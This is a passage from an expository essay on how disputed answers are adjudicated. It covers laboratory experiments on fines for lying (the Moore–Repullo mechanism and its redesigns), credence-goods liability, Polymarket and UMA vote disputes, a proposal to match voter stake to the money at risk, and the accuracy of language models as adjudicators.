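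In the basic model, cases are either easy, with one side's arguments clearly stronger, or hard, with the arguments evenly balanced. Both sides predict the same verdict in an easy case, so they settle. Only hard cases reach the judge, who decides them by the views she already held or, if she had none, more or less at random. Reading the arguments is therefore a waste of her time. But if she stops reading, people with weak cases have a reason to go to court, and reading becomes worthwhile again.

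This has the same structure as the checking problem, and Katz and Sandroni resolve it the same way, with judges who examine the merits only some of the time. When arguments are easier to evaluate, fewer easy cases reach court and so there are fewer avoidable errors, but judges don't evaluate the arguments more often. The strength of this selection effect depends on the circumstances, and easy cases can even be slightly more likely than hard ones to go to court.

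Some disputes at UMA are easy to settle. According to its FAQs, many proposals draw a dispute because they come too early, such as one that names the winner of the Super Bowl five minutes before the game ends. A voter can settle such a dispute by checking the time. If the list of approved proposers has removed mainly disputes like these, UMA's voters now see fewer disputes, but a larger share of them are hard.

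An adjudicator is difficult to judge by its record because the questions that lead to disputes may be unusually hard. Suppose X would rule correctly on 99.9 per cent of easy questions and 60 per cent of hard ones, and that 1 per cent of questions are hard. X would be right about 99.5 per cent of the time if it ruled on everything, but its record would be only 60 per cent correct if only the hard questions led to disputes. That is poor protection for people with hard questions, but a liar challenged over an easy question would have one chance in a thousand of getting away with it, not a 40 per cent chance, provided that X still reads the evidence.

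## What laboratory experiments show about fines for lying

Optimistic oracles and Knuteson's protocol both depend on people looking ahead. A person tempted to lie has to foresee a challenge or a bad verdict, and a person with a true answer has to trust that she won't lose her money anyway. Economists have tested in the laboratory whether people reason this way, often using rules that John Moore and Rafael Repullo published in 1988. The Moore–Repullo mechanism fines liars even though the arbitrator never sees any evidence.

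### The Moore–Repullo mechanism

Suppose a buyer and a seller both know how good a product is, but no court could find out. They would like to agree in advance on a high price for a good product and a low price for a bad one. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, tested a version in which the product is worth either 70 or 20 to the buyer, and the price should be half its value:

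1. The buyer announces "high" or "low".
2. The seller can accept the announcement, in which case the buyer pays 35 for "high" or 10 for "low". Otherwise she challenges it.
3. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 25 and gets a new offer. He can have the product for 75 if he announced "high", or for 25 if he announced "low".
4. If he takes the offer, the seller receives his fine as well as the new price. If he refuses, she also pays a fine of 25, nobody gets the product, and both fines go to a third party.

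The new offer tests the buyer's honesty, because someone who announced "low" will want to pay 25 only if the product is really worth 70. These are the possible results when it is:

| Buyer announces | Seller | Buyer's response to the new offer | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Accepts | – | 35 | 35 |
| High | Challenges | Takes it | −30 | 100 |
| High | Challenges | Refuses it | −25 | −25 |
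| Low | Accepts | – | 60 | 10 |
| Low | Challenges | Takes it | 20 | 50 |
| Low | Challenges | Refuses it | −25 | −25 |

Economists predict what people will do by starting with the last decision and working backwards, a method called backward induction. If the buyer has lied and the seller has challenged him, he has lost 25 whatever he does next. He can still pay 25 for something worth 70, so he takes the offer. The seller can foresee this, so she challenges the lie and earns 50 instead of 10. The buyer can foresee the challenge, so he announces "high" and gets 35 instead of the 20 he would get by lying.

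The seller has no reason to challenge a true announcement, because the new price is always 5 more than the value the buyer announced. An honest buyer would refuse it, and the seller would lose 25. If the product is worth only 20, the buyer won't announce "high", since he would have to pay 35 for it. In theory, then, the buyer always tells the truth, the seller never challenges him and nobody pays a fine. Aghion and colleagues note that such mechanisms can in theory achieve almost any outcome a designer wants, yet people hardly ever use them.

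### Buyers who feared a false challenge

The experiment took place at the University of Melbourne in 2009 with 348 students, half of them buyers and half sellers. They played 20 rounds and changed partners every round. In ten of the rounds, they knew the product's exact value. The instructions listed the payoffs for every possible outcome, and the students answered practice questions beforehand. They earned about 51 Australian dollars on average.

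When both sides knew that the product was worth 70, buyers still announced "low" 30.8 per cent of the time. The rate fell to about a quarter and stayed there for the last four rounds. Buyers kept lying even though sellers challenged 93.4 per cent of the lies and only about 4 per cent of true "high" announcements. Once challenged, buyers who had lied nearly always took the new offer. At those rates, a buyer who chose the more profitable response to each challenge would earn about 23 by lying and 33 by telling the truth.

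An honest buyer would gain 35 if he went unchallenged but lose 25 if the seller falsely challenged him, while a liar would still earn 20 after a challenge, so lying was safer. Even a buyer who was certain that the seller would challenge a lie would do better to lie if he thought a true announcement had more than a one-in-four chance of being challenged.

Aghion and colleagues ran a follow-up with 90 people over 30 or 40 rounds, in which buyers could earn money for stating their beliefs accurately.

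| | Buyers' average belief | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Seller challenges a lie | 58.7% | 85.0% |
| Seller challenges a true "high" | 30.4% | 9.1% |

Given buyers' average beliefs, lying would earn a buyer about 37 and telling the truth about 17. At the actual rates, lying would earn 26 and telling the truth 30. Even in most cases where buyers told the truth, their beliefs implied that lying would earn them more. Aghion and colleagues infer that many of these buyers were honest because they disliked lying, so the fines can't account for all of the honesty.

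More experience didn't correct buyers' pessimism, partly because a buyer who always lies never sees how sellers respond to a truthful answer. About 27 per cent of buyers in the follow-up lied in each of the last ten rounds, and they accounted for nearly two-thirds of all the lies.

To test whether fear was the cause, the researchers ran sessions in which sellers couldn't challenge a "high" announcement. Among buyers who reached the exact-knowledge rounds in the second half of a session, the rate of lying fell to 7.1 per cent. Barring these challenges works when only the buyer has to report and only understating helps him, but not when both sides have to tell the truth.

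In the other ten rounds of the main experiment, the buyer and seller each saw a separate signal of the product's value that was right either 95 or 90 per cent of the time.

| | Exact knowledge | Signs 95% reliable | Signs 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer announces "low" after a high sign | 30.8% | 45.9% | 52.2% |
| Seller with a high sign challenges "low" | 93.4% | 85.2% | 88.6% |
| Seller with a low sign challenges "low" | 4.8% | 20.7% | 18.8% |

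Even signs that were 99 per cent reliable produced about as many lies as signs that were 95 per cent reliable.

Backward induction explains part of this. Suppose everyone is honest, and a buyer who has seen a low sign announces "low". If the seller challenges him, he will conclude that she saw a high sign. Either sign could be wrong, so he will expect the product to be worth 45 on average and be willing to pay 25 for it. But then a seller could profit by challenging him even if she had also seen a low sign. Universal honesty is therefore not an equilibrium, however rare the errors are. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of sixty years of research, treats this fragility as the main negative result about mechanisms with several stages.

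### Retaliation against fair challenges

Aghion and colleagues chose the amounts in the Melbourne experiment to make revenge unattractive to buyers. A buyer who had lied and then refused the new offer would lose 45 to make the seller lose 75. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, studied much larger fines, under which revenge cost the buyer very little.

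In their experiment, the seller first decided how hard to work. High effort cost her 120 and made the product worth 260 to the buyer, while low effort cost 30 and made it worth 120. The buyer then announced a value from 100 to 300, in steps of 20, and a higher announcement raised the price. After a challenge, he could buy the product for 5 more than he had announced. Each fine was 250.

Suppose the product is worth 260 and the buyer announces 240, which saves him 15 on the price. The rules in the paper's online appendix give these payoffs, before the seller's cost of effort:

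| | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Seller accepts 240 | 85 | 175 |
| Seller challenges, buyer takes the new offer | −235 | 495 |
| Seller challenges, buyer refuses | −250 | −250 |

By the time the buyer has to decide, refusing costs him only 15 more than accepting, but it costs the seller 745. He will refuse if he is willing to give up just over two cents to make her lose a dollar. The seller expects to gain by challenging only if she thinks he is more than 57 per cent likely to accept.

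In the first ten rounds, after sellers made a high effort, buyers told small lies like this one 54 per cent of the time. Sellers challenged only 26 per cent of the small lies, and buyers refused about 94 per cent of the offers that followed. Most sellers who faced a small lie expected a refusal, and 82 per cent of buyers thought a challenge to 240 was unlikely or would never happen.

The buyers were too optimistic about lying. Retaliation had made challenges rare, but sellers still challenged announcements of 240 about 18 per cent of the time, and a buyer who then refused the offer ended up 320 worse off than if he had told the truth. On average, the lie left buyers about 45 worse off than an honest announcement that nobody challenged.

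Fehr and colleagues argue that the refusals can't all have been mistakes. Taking the offer always paid more, so people making random errors should have refused it at most half the time. Two weeks earlier, the buyers had answered a questionnaire about returning unkindness. Those who scored above the median were about 22 percentage points more likely to tell small lies, presumably because they knew they would refuse the offer.

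Misunderstanding played some part. The researchers gave 80 other people extra instructions and had them practise for six rounds against a computer that always made the most profitable move. Small lies after high effort fell to 19 per cent, and sellers challenged 72 per cent of them. But buyers still refused about half of the offers that followed justified challenges. The average pair earned a total of 54.5, but could have been sure of 90 without arbitration.

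After ten rounds, participants could opt out of the mechanism. Buyers did so 58 per cent of the time under the original rules and 57 per cent after the extra training. In *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight*, an earlier version of the paper, Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2014) suggested that this was why such mechanisms are so rare outside the laboratory. The title likens large fines to guns because they may prevent disputes but make any that occur much more destructive.

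Smaller fines did not stop buyers from lying or refusing offers. When Fehr and colleagues cut the fine to 80 and lowered the initial prices by 20, sellers who had made a high effort challenged every understatement. However, buyers still refused 64 per cent of the offers that followed small lies. In 41 per cent of the high-effort trades, the buyer announced 100, the lowest possible value, and was ready to accept the consequences. He would pay 105 for the product and 80 for the fine, which left him a gain of 75. An honest buyer would gain 90 if the seller accepted his announcement, but lose 80 if the seller challenged it and he refused the new offer. A buyer who put the chance of a false challenge above about 9 per cent was therefore better off announcing 100.

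### Rules designed for angry people

Fehr and colleagues then designed a mechanism to make the seller angry when he decides whether to challenge the buyer. Buyer and seller announce the value at the same time, and if they agree, they trade at the corresponding price. If they disagree, the seller immediately pays a fine and then decides whether to challenge. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine and gets a new offer, as before, but the seller pays nothing further if the buyer refuses it.

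The buyer's lie has just cost an honest seller money, which gives her a motive to retaliate. Challenging him is also less risky. Suppose the fines are still 250 and the buyer announces 240 for a product worth 260. If she challenges and he refuses the new offer, she loses the 175 he would have paid her but pays no extra fine. Even if she isn't angry, she now gains on average by challenging if he is more than 35 per cent likely to accept, compared with 57 per cent under the original rules.

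This worked much better. In 53 of the first 400 trades, the two announcements differed because the buyer had understated the value. Sellers challenged 50 of these understatements, and buyers accepted 37 of the new offers. These first trades were still expensive, because people also disagreed for other reasons, and 76 of the 400 trades collapsed. In the next phase, sellers put in high effort in 366 of 400 trades, and more than 90% of both buyers' and sellers' subsequent announcements were true.

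The new rules have a weakness that the old ones lacked. A seller who expects the buyer to announce 240 can avoid her fine by announcing 240 too. Fehr and colleagues prove that both sides can settle on the same falsehood in some cases where the original mechanism would lead only to the truth. Caragiannis and Schwartzbach's jurors, whose pay depended on agreeing with one another, had a similar problem.

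In *Getting Dynamic Implementation to Work*, Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023) proposed a different mechanism, with only two stages and simultaneous reports. They proved that, unlike the Moore–Repullo mechanism, it still works when people's knowledge contains small errors. In the laboratory, it led to high rates of truth-telling with both exact and imperfect knowledge. It also did better than various other mechanisms on truth-telling and efficiency, and participants were willing to use it when they had a choice.

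Earlier research also suggested keeping the rules short. Aghion and colleagues cite an experiment by Sefton and Yavas in which mechanisms with 8 and 12 stages did worse than one with 4, although only the longer ones were incentive-compatible.

The successful redesigns are good evidence that particular rules caused the failures and that fines can work, but weaker evidence that the same rules would work among people with other motives. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* still lists a systematic theory of mechanisms for people who depart from standard economic assumptions as an unsolved problem, so designers have to use experiments to learn which motives matter.

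### Liability for bad service

Buyers and sellers in these experiments usually knew the same facts. When Q buys a molecule, A may know much more about it than she does. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, studied markets with this imbalance. A credence good is a product or service whose buyer can't judge what he needs. For example, a mechanic may do too little to fix a car, sell a larger repair than it needs, or charge for work he never did.

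The experiment had 936 participants and covered all 16 combinations of four conditions. Under liability, the seller had to provide a service good enough to solve the buyer's problem. Under verifiability, she had to charge for the service she had actually provided. Of the other two conditions, one let buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and the other let them choose among several sellers.

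Under standard assumptions, either liability or verifiability should be enough to make the market efficient. A liable mechanic has to fix the car, and a larger repair than necessary only adds to her costs. A mechanic who can't misstate her work can set prices that earn her the same profit on every repair. If a small repair costs her 20 and a large one 60, she can charge 50 and 90 and make 30 on either, so she has no reason to choose the wrong one.

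In practice, liability was crucial to efficiency, while verifiability made little or no difference. Competition lowered prices and maximised trade, but without liability it didn't make the market more efficient, because sellers often provided too little. Letting buyers recognise sellers also had little effect.

In a paid answer, verifiability is like X's check that A has sent a fully specified molecule. The check assures Q that she got the kind of answer she paid for, but the answer may still be wrong. A's stake is closer to liability, so the experiment gives some support to Knuteson's emphasis on stakes. The support is limited because liable sellers in the experiment could not provide inadequate service, whereas A can send a wrong molecule and risk losing $50. Dulleck and colleagues therefore measured the benefit of perfect enforcement, and a stake would probably achieve less.

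More than money influences sellers. In a review of research on credence goods, Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) also discuss sellers' concern for others and their personal characteristics. This fits the Melbourne buyers who told the truth even though they expected to lose by it.

### From the laboratory to paid answers

Knuteson could not simply add a Moore–Repullo stage to his protocol. The new offer reveals a lie because a buyer who refuses it loses the product. Q already has the molecule when she reports on it, so she would keep it even if she refused. As with a refund, the test might work if A had sent only an unlabelled sample.

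The fear of false punishment is more likely to carry over. Suppose X actually fails 9 per cent of right answers, about the rate at which sellers in the Melbourne follow-up challenged truthful buyers, and never passes a wrong one. On the $50 terms, A should then answer if she is more than 55 per cent sure. If she is as pessimistic as the buyers and expects X to fail 30 per cent of right answers, she will answer only if she is more than 71 per cent sure, and with a $450 stake she will never answer. The buyers' fear led them to lie because lying was safe, while the safe choice for A is to say nothing. She would then never learn that her fears were exaggerated, like the buyers who always lied.

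Spite could affect Q's report as well. Buyers gave up 15 to punish a seller whose challenge had just cost them 250. Punishing A with a false report costs Q nothing unless X rejects it. But she has less cause for anger than the buyers did, because A can't fine her. She is most likely to be angry if the molecule fails, in which case an honest report punishes A anyway.

Researchers have tested only some of the features that matter for paid answers:

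| Feature of paid answers | What the experiments did | Did they test its effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Q and A are anonymous | The experiments on fines gave people a new partner every round. Dulleck and colleagues let some buyers recognise earlier sellers. | For services, where it made little difference, but not for fines |
| Forfeited money goes to an outsider | Under the Moore–Repullo rules, both fines left the deal if the buyer refused the new offer. If he accepted, the seller received his fine. | No, they never changed only the recipient |
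| The adjudicator examines evidence | The arbitrator acted only on the announcements. | No |

Still, buyers used refusals to retaliate against people they would not meet in the next round, so anonymity doesn't prevent spite. They also gained no money by refusing, because neither party received the fines. Giving A's forfeited stake to charity may therefore not stop an angry Q from falsely reporting a failure.

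Requiring evidence could help with both fear and spite, because Q would have to convince X that the molecule had failed. The benefit would depend on whether A trusted X to recognise a botched experiment. The Melbourne buyers expected more than three times as many false challenges as they faced, so honest people might still be reluctant to put up a stake even if the adjudicator were accurate.

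## What disputed prediction markets show

Kn-X left no trading record, and people in laboratory experiments can lose only small sums. Polymarket has a much larger record of how bonded answers work when real money depends on them. Its customers buy shares in an answer. A "Yes" share pays $1 if the answer is yes and nothing otherwise, and a "No" share does the reverse. Anyone who can push through a false "Yes" can therefore make nearly worthless shares pay $1 each.

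### How often answers reach a vote

According to ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), 435,672 markets settled on Polymarket between January 2021 and mid-March 2026, with $54.4 billion wagered. Kota reports that about 1.5 per cent of UMA proposals are disputed. Polymarket told Barron's that only 0.21 per cent of its markets had gone to a vote of UMA's token holders in the past twelve months (Devor, *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, 2026). If both percentages hold for Polymarket, about six in seven disputes end with a second proposal rather than a vote.

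The number of disputes is growing quickly. Devor counted 354 votes on Polymarket questions in March 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier. *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Osipovich and Kessler (2026), reports that more than 1,150 Polymarket bets had led to disputes in 2026 by mid-May, already more than in all of 2025 (The Defiant, 2026). Outlook Money reports that Bloomberg's Emily Nicolle and Demetrios Pogkas found nearly 2,000 disputed contracts in a year, including 230 in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier.

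These counts are hard to reconcile with each other or with Polymarket's percentage. If 2,000 contracts were 0.21 per cent of the total, Polymarket would have handled about 950,000 in a year, more than twice as many as ACDC counted in over five years. Rapid growth may explain part of the gap. Polymarket also settles some short-lived markets directly from data feeds, according to *SoK*, a survey of prediction market designs (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025). Counting those markets in the total would make votes look rarer than they are among questions that need a human answer.

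The percentage of markets disputed is also a poor measure of the money involved. The 230 contracts disputed in April covered more than $1 billion, an average of over $4 million each, while ACDC found that half of all Polymarket markets had a trading volume below $5,817.

Many votes are about simple mistakes. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026 by result.

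| Voters' decision | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Too early to answer | 1,792 | 54% |
| Yes | 823 | 25% |
| No | 640 | 19% |
| Unknown | 68 | 2% |

A proposer who answers too early usually gains nothing and loses the bond, so most of these cases are probably due to carelessness. The votes that cause problems are among the other 46 per cent.

### Who votes

UMA's votes and Polymarket's bets are both on public blockchains, so reporters could compare them. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) describes an analysis by Osipovich and Kessler that linked at least 60 per cent of the past year's active UMA voters directly to Polymarket accounts. In roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had bet on the result. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes.

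Devor instead drew a random sample of 50 Polymarket questions that UMA's voters had settled over four months, and used an AI coding tool to search the blockchain data. In 36 of them, at least one voter had an active bet on the question, and every such voter voted in line with their bet. The difference between one in five and 36 in 50 is too large to be due to chance, so the two newspapers probably defined a dispute or a financial stake differently.

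A vote that matches the voter's bet doesn't prove dishonesty, since someone who believes the answer is "No" will both buy "No" shares and vote "No". UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Barron's that the votes in question hadn't changed any results. Scout, a pseudonymous voter who routinely bets on disputes, told the Journal that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest", as quoted by Webull. People who bet on a question do have a reason to learn about it, but they also have a reason to vote for the answer they bet on, even if what they learn contradicts it.

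Votes are also concentrated in a few wallets. Bloomberg attributed about half of the votes in Polymarket disputes to nine wallets. Rahman and colleagues found that the top five wallets controlled 45.6 per cent of UMA's votes and the top 13 more than 65 per cent, enough to pass any answer. One person can own several wallets, and one wallet can hold tokens for many people, so there could be fewer or more independent voters than these figures suggest.

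Voters lose tokens for incorrect votes, but the penalty looks too small to outweigh what they could win from a bet. Polymarket replied to Barron's that the penalty gives voters a strong reason to be honest whatever bets they hold. But a voter who backs the losing answer with a million UMA tokens, worth about $510,000 in May 2026, loses about 0.1 per cent of them, or $510, and a bet that pays $1,000 would more than cover that loss.

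The penalty also depends on how others vote. If a false answer wins, the voters who told the truth pay the fine. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) explains that a voter who wants the largest reward should ask what the majority is likely to decide. Like the jurors in Caragiannis and Schwartzbach's model, she will vote for the truth if she expects the others to do so. Voters can easily agree on the truth when it is obvious, but when it isn't, they may look for something else to agree on, such as the opinion of the voter with the most voting power.

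Devor describes a market in which this seems to have happened. About $12 million depended on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026. Trump said that he had, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. On 29 March, a voter with roughly 10 per cent of the votes announced a "Yes" vote on the chat service Discord. The market's odds of "Yes" then climbed to 96.5 per cent, though there was no fresh news. After Polymarket declared that there was no consensus of credible reporting, dozens of voters switched sides and the market settled as "No".

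Sealed ballots don't stop people from announcing their votes, and trading continues during a vote. A large voter could buy "Yes" shares, announce a "Yes" vote and sell the shares at the higher price, whatever the final ruling. Devor doesn't claim that the voter in this case did so.

### The Ukrainian mineral deal

A March 2025 market on the question "Ukraine agrees to Trump mineral deal before April?" reached a trading volume of about $7 million. According to Liu and colleagues, no qualifying agreement existed when someone proposed "Yes" as the answer. Others challenged the proposal, but UMA's voters accepted it and the "Yes" shares paid out.

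This was a false answer to a reasonably clear question. Voters could see from public evidence that the agreement hadn't happened, and they should have ruled that it was too early to say. Polymarket blamed a large UMA holder for what it called an "unprecedented" attack on the vote, according to a news report that Liu and colleagues cite. Rahman and colleagues suggest how such an attack can succeed without a majority. If large holders visibly back the wrong answer early, smaller holders may join them to avoid the fine for voting with the losing side.

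The bonds worked as UMA intended, since people noticed the false answer and put up money to challenge it. The failure came at the vote, and a larger bond behind the original proposal would not have corrected it.

### Zelensky's suit

Another market, titled "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?", covered the Ukrainian president's public appearances between 22 May and 30 June 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Wen and colleagues report that some people called this a suit, while others objected that he wore no tie or that the pieces didn't match. People proposed both "Yes" and "No", others disputed both, and UMA's voters settled on "No" in July.

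Wen and colleagues put trading volume at more than $200 million, and The Defiant reports $237 million. A $750 bond is about one three-hundred-thousandth of that. Volume overstates what people stood to lose, because it counts the same share again each time someone sells it, but the bond was still tiny by comparison.

Traders accused large token holders of manipulating the result, which Lambur denied. Even an honest vote would have left many traders dissatisfied, because they disagreed about the meaning of "suit", not about what Zelensky was wearing. The market needed a definition of the word, or a named person to apply one, before betting opened.

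An ambiguous question also affects who will put up a bond. On Polymarket's usual terms, a disputer risks $750 to gain $250. If the vote is equally likely to go either way, the disputer loses $250 on average, so someone with no bet has no financial reason to dispute. A trader with $100,000 in "Yes" shares will accept that loss for a better chance of winning the bet. The people who propose and challenge answers to such a question will therefore mostly be people who have bet on it.

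### Strategy's bitcoin sale

The Block's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) describes an $85 million market on whether Strategy, a company run by Michael Saylor that holds large amounts of bitcoin, would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. Strategy sold 32 bitcoins in the last days of May but disclosed the sale in a filing on 1 June.

Two proposals of "No" were challenged. Polymarket also stated in a note added to the market that neither the company, blockchain data nor credible reporting had confirmed a sale in time, and that "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." Protos, which reproduces the note in *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray*, objects that the market had explicitly asked when the sale would occur, not when the company would announce it.

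UMA's voters upheld "No" in Polymarket's market on a Strategy bitcoin sale. According to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*, a trader called willo2 argued before the result that the voters had no choice, because Polymarket's change had put the outcome "literally in the rules". Willo2 claimed to have lost $500,000 by betting on "Yes" on 1 June, when Polymarket allegedly still had the market open.

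"No" was the right answer under the note but looks wrong under the original question. The voters may have been honest, but the operator had determined their answer by adding the note after people had placed their bets. If the question had counted any sale by 31 May that the company disclosed by 15 June, the filing would have settled it as "Yes". If it had required public confirmation by 31 May, traders would have known not to bet on a late filing.

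In July, traders sued Polymarket over the ruling, alleging that its way of determining the truth is open to manipulation (Vigna 2026, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*).

Traders have had similar disputes over other words. In June 2026, a $345 million Polymarket bet on peace with Iran was in dispute because an interim agreement might not count as "permanent" (Dina, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, 2026). Polymarket traders also bet more than $59 million on whether the company's own American platform would go live in 2025, then disagreed over whether a quiet opening to a few testers was enough (Bloomberg, *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself*, 2025).

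### What a $750 bond can do

Suppose the right answer is "No", but Max has bought a million "Yes" shares at five cents each. If the market resolves to "Yes", the shares will pay him $1 million, which is an outside gain. He posts Polymarket's usual $750 bond and proposes "Yes". If an unchallenged proposal succeeds and a challenged one always fails, lying is profitable for him unless the chance of a challenge is above 99.92 per cent.

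A bond large enough to deter Max would drive away honest proposers. If the chance of a challenge were 90 per cent, the bond would have to exceed $111,000. An honest proposer who usually earns $5 would then need to be more than 99.99 per cent sure of her answer and have $111,000 to spare.

In practice, traders on the other side of the bet are the main deterrent. Someone sold Max his "Yes" shares or holds "No" shares that would become worthless if "Yes" won, and anyone with $10,000 at risk has good reason to spend $750 on a challenge. If Max's allies propose "Yes" again, another $750 sends the question to a vote. A low bond helps because people with modest bets can afford to object.

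After that, the market's safety depends on the vote. UMA relies partly on voters wanting to protect the value of their tokens, much as Knuteson relies on X wanting future business. If a group of voters with $5 million in tokens passes a false answer and the price then falls by a fifth, the group loses $1 million. The prospect of that loss deters the group only from attacks that would earn less than $1 million. All UMA tokens were worth about $46 million in May 2026, and the price had fallen 98 per cent from its 2021 peak. A lower price makes votes cheaper to buy and leaves voters with less to lose. Rahman and colleagues warn that successful attacks could lower the price further and so encourage more attacks.

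Polymarket can also protect traders less formally, by restricting who proposes answers, publishing notes on how to read a question, and compensating traders. In 2024, UMA's voters found too little evidence that Barron Trump had helped create a cryptocurrency called DJT, a question on which people had bet more than $1 million. Polymarket disagreed and promised a "near-term solution", according to DL News. Devor reports that Polymarket has refunded traders at least once after a vote it considered wrong. But refunds depend on Polymarket's goodwill, and its notes can also cause losses, as they did in the Strategy market.

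### A proposal to match the stake to the bet

Liu and colleagues propose to require more stake when more money depends on the answer. They keep bonded proposals and challenges, as at UMA, but change what happens after a challenge:

1. The protocol estimates the most that anyone could gain from a false ruling, for instance from the total value of the shares that people still hold.
2. It announces a reward for voting, and voters decide how much of their stake to risk on this question.
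3. If they commit enough, they check the evidence and vote, and the market pays out.
4. Their stake stays locked for a time. Anyone who thinks the ruling was false can put up a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer.
5. If the reviewer agrees, the voters who backed the false answer lose the stake they had committed, and the money compensates traders. The payout itself stands.

Let π be the largest possible gain from a false ruling and α the share of votes needed to control the result. The voters must commit at least

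r = π/α.

If a false ruling could gain someone $1 million and controlling the ruling takes 65 per cent of the votes, the voters must together commit about $1.54 million. Anyone who controls 65 per cent of that has at least $1 million to lose, so a false ruling can't be profitable if the reviewer always catches it.

Voters may use the same stake for several markets, which saves money but could leave too little stake securing each one. The protocol therefore divides each market's required stake among its voters in proportion to what they commit, and checks that no voter's total exceeds her stake. Suppose one voter has $1 million and is the only backer of two markets that each need $600,000. She cannot support both, because together they need $1.2 million. Liu and colleagues prove that if every market has enough stake and every voter passes this check, no group can profit from false rulings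 in any combination of the markets.

Voters also need a reason to read the evidence, so each market offers a fixed reward that they share in proportion to their stake. Suppose a market needs $1.3 million in stakes, Ann has $1 million and Ben has $500,000, and checking the evidence costs each of them $10. Ben would get a third of the reward, so the reward must be at least $30 for him to take part. With a $30 reward, someone with only $50,000 would receive about a dollar and stay out.

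Liu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given reward can attract enough stake is computationally hard in general, even for one market. They instead go through voters from the lowest to the highest cost of checking per dollar of stake, adding each one who would at least break even. This produces an equilibrium, though possibly not the cheapest one.

The test covered 3,029 Polymarket questions disputed before June 2026, using the value of outstanding shares at the time and UMA's actual token distribution. The cost of checking was unknown, so the test used averages of $0.20, $1 and $4 per voter, the last representing about 20 minutes' work. Among markets with enough stake, 99 per cent needed a reward of no more than about $20, $120 and $480 respectively, and a single forfeited $750 bond would cover any of these.

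For 24 of the markets, even the entire available UMA stake was too small to meet the requirement. In those markets, the possible gain from a false ruling exceeded the value of the votes needed to produce it. Liu and colleagues would send such cases straight to the reviewer. They also found that the available stake was below about $7.7 million at some points in UMA's history, which would have been too little to protect a market with $5 million outstanding.

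Rewards are low partly because one or two large holders can often provide all the stake. This makes a vote cheap but concentrates voting power, so security depends on how much those holders could lose, not on how many there are. The required stake could also become too low if people kept trading during the vote, as they do on Polymarket today, and the possible gain grew.

The proof assumes that somebody always appeals against a false ruling and that the reviewer always recognises that the ruling is false. It also assumes that every participating voter checks the evidence and learns the truth, which leaves out voters who save effort by copying a large holder. The proposal therefore relies on a trustworthy reviewer instead of a trustworthy crowd of voters, though the reviewer will have far fewer cases to decide.

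Taking away a voter's stake makes sense only if her answer was wrong. The penalty might have helped with the market on the Ukrainian mineral deal, where a reviewer could have shown that the ruling was false. It is harder to justify in the markets on Zelensky's suit and Strategy's sale, where people disagreed about what a right answer would be. Liu and colleagues give both as examples of the ambiguous questions they exclude.

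### Platforms that rule on their own markets

Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, keeps the final say on all its markets. Its staff check each outcome against sources named in advance, such as official statistics or league results, and an Outcome Review Committee handles ambiguous cases, as Kota describes. A spokesperson told Barron's that Kalshi tries to prevent disputes by writing contracts that provide for every possible outcome.

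When an exchange's own staff decide the result, a trader with a large bet can't buy votes. The exchange has no direct stake in the result, because the losers' money pays the winners. In that respect it resembles Knuteson's adjudicator. But it could still favour its best customers, and traders have to trust one company to be honest and competent. Staff also have to examine every market, while UMA's voters see only the few that people dispute twice.

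Roberts (2025), in Fortune, rates Kalshi slightly above Polymarket for handling disputes more carefully and calls Polymarket's process "murky". The two are hard to compare fairly because reporters could examine UMA's conflicts of interest only by matching public votes with public bets, and Kalshi's staff don't leave a similar public record. Domer, a trader who has used prediction markets since 2007, told Barron's that neither company had worked out how to settle questions properly.

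Polymarket's international platform, which handles most of the trading, still uses UMA, but its newer American one doesn't. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, admitted in March 2026 that the process was "messy" and said fixes were coming, according to Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage*. *Polymarket Tests Protocol V2 for More Complex Prediction Markets* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the company was testing new contracts that could work with different oracles. Disputes still went through the old procedure in early December, when a market about bitcoin wallets attributed to the currency's inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, entered final review after two challenges, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026).

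### Language models as adjudicators

A language model can read the evidence and has no bets of its own. Kota reports that a model-based system built by UMA gets about 90 per cent of answers right, for half a cent each. The tests that provided error rates for Knuteson's adjudicator also show that accuracy depends heavily on the subject. On Polymarket questions, GPT-4o was right 99.7 per cent of the time on sports but 84.3 per cent on politics. In Kota's test on Kalshi questions, accuracy was above 92 per cent on sports and finance and below 67 per cent on cryptocurrencies and companies.

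Disputed questions seem to be harder. GPT-4o agreed with the final ruling in 78.4 per cent of the disputed markets that Wen and colleagues studied, about 11 percentage points below its accuracy on Polymarket questions in general. The tests used different methods, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Three newer models scored about ten points higher than GPT-4o on the disputed markets. They were also consistent; Qwen Max, for example, gave the same answer in all three attempts on 96 per cent of the markets.

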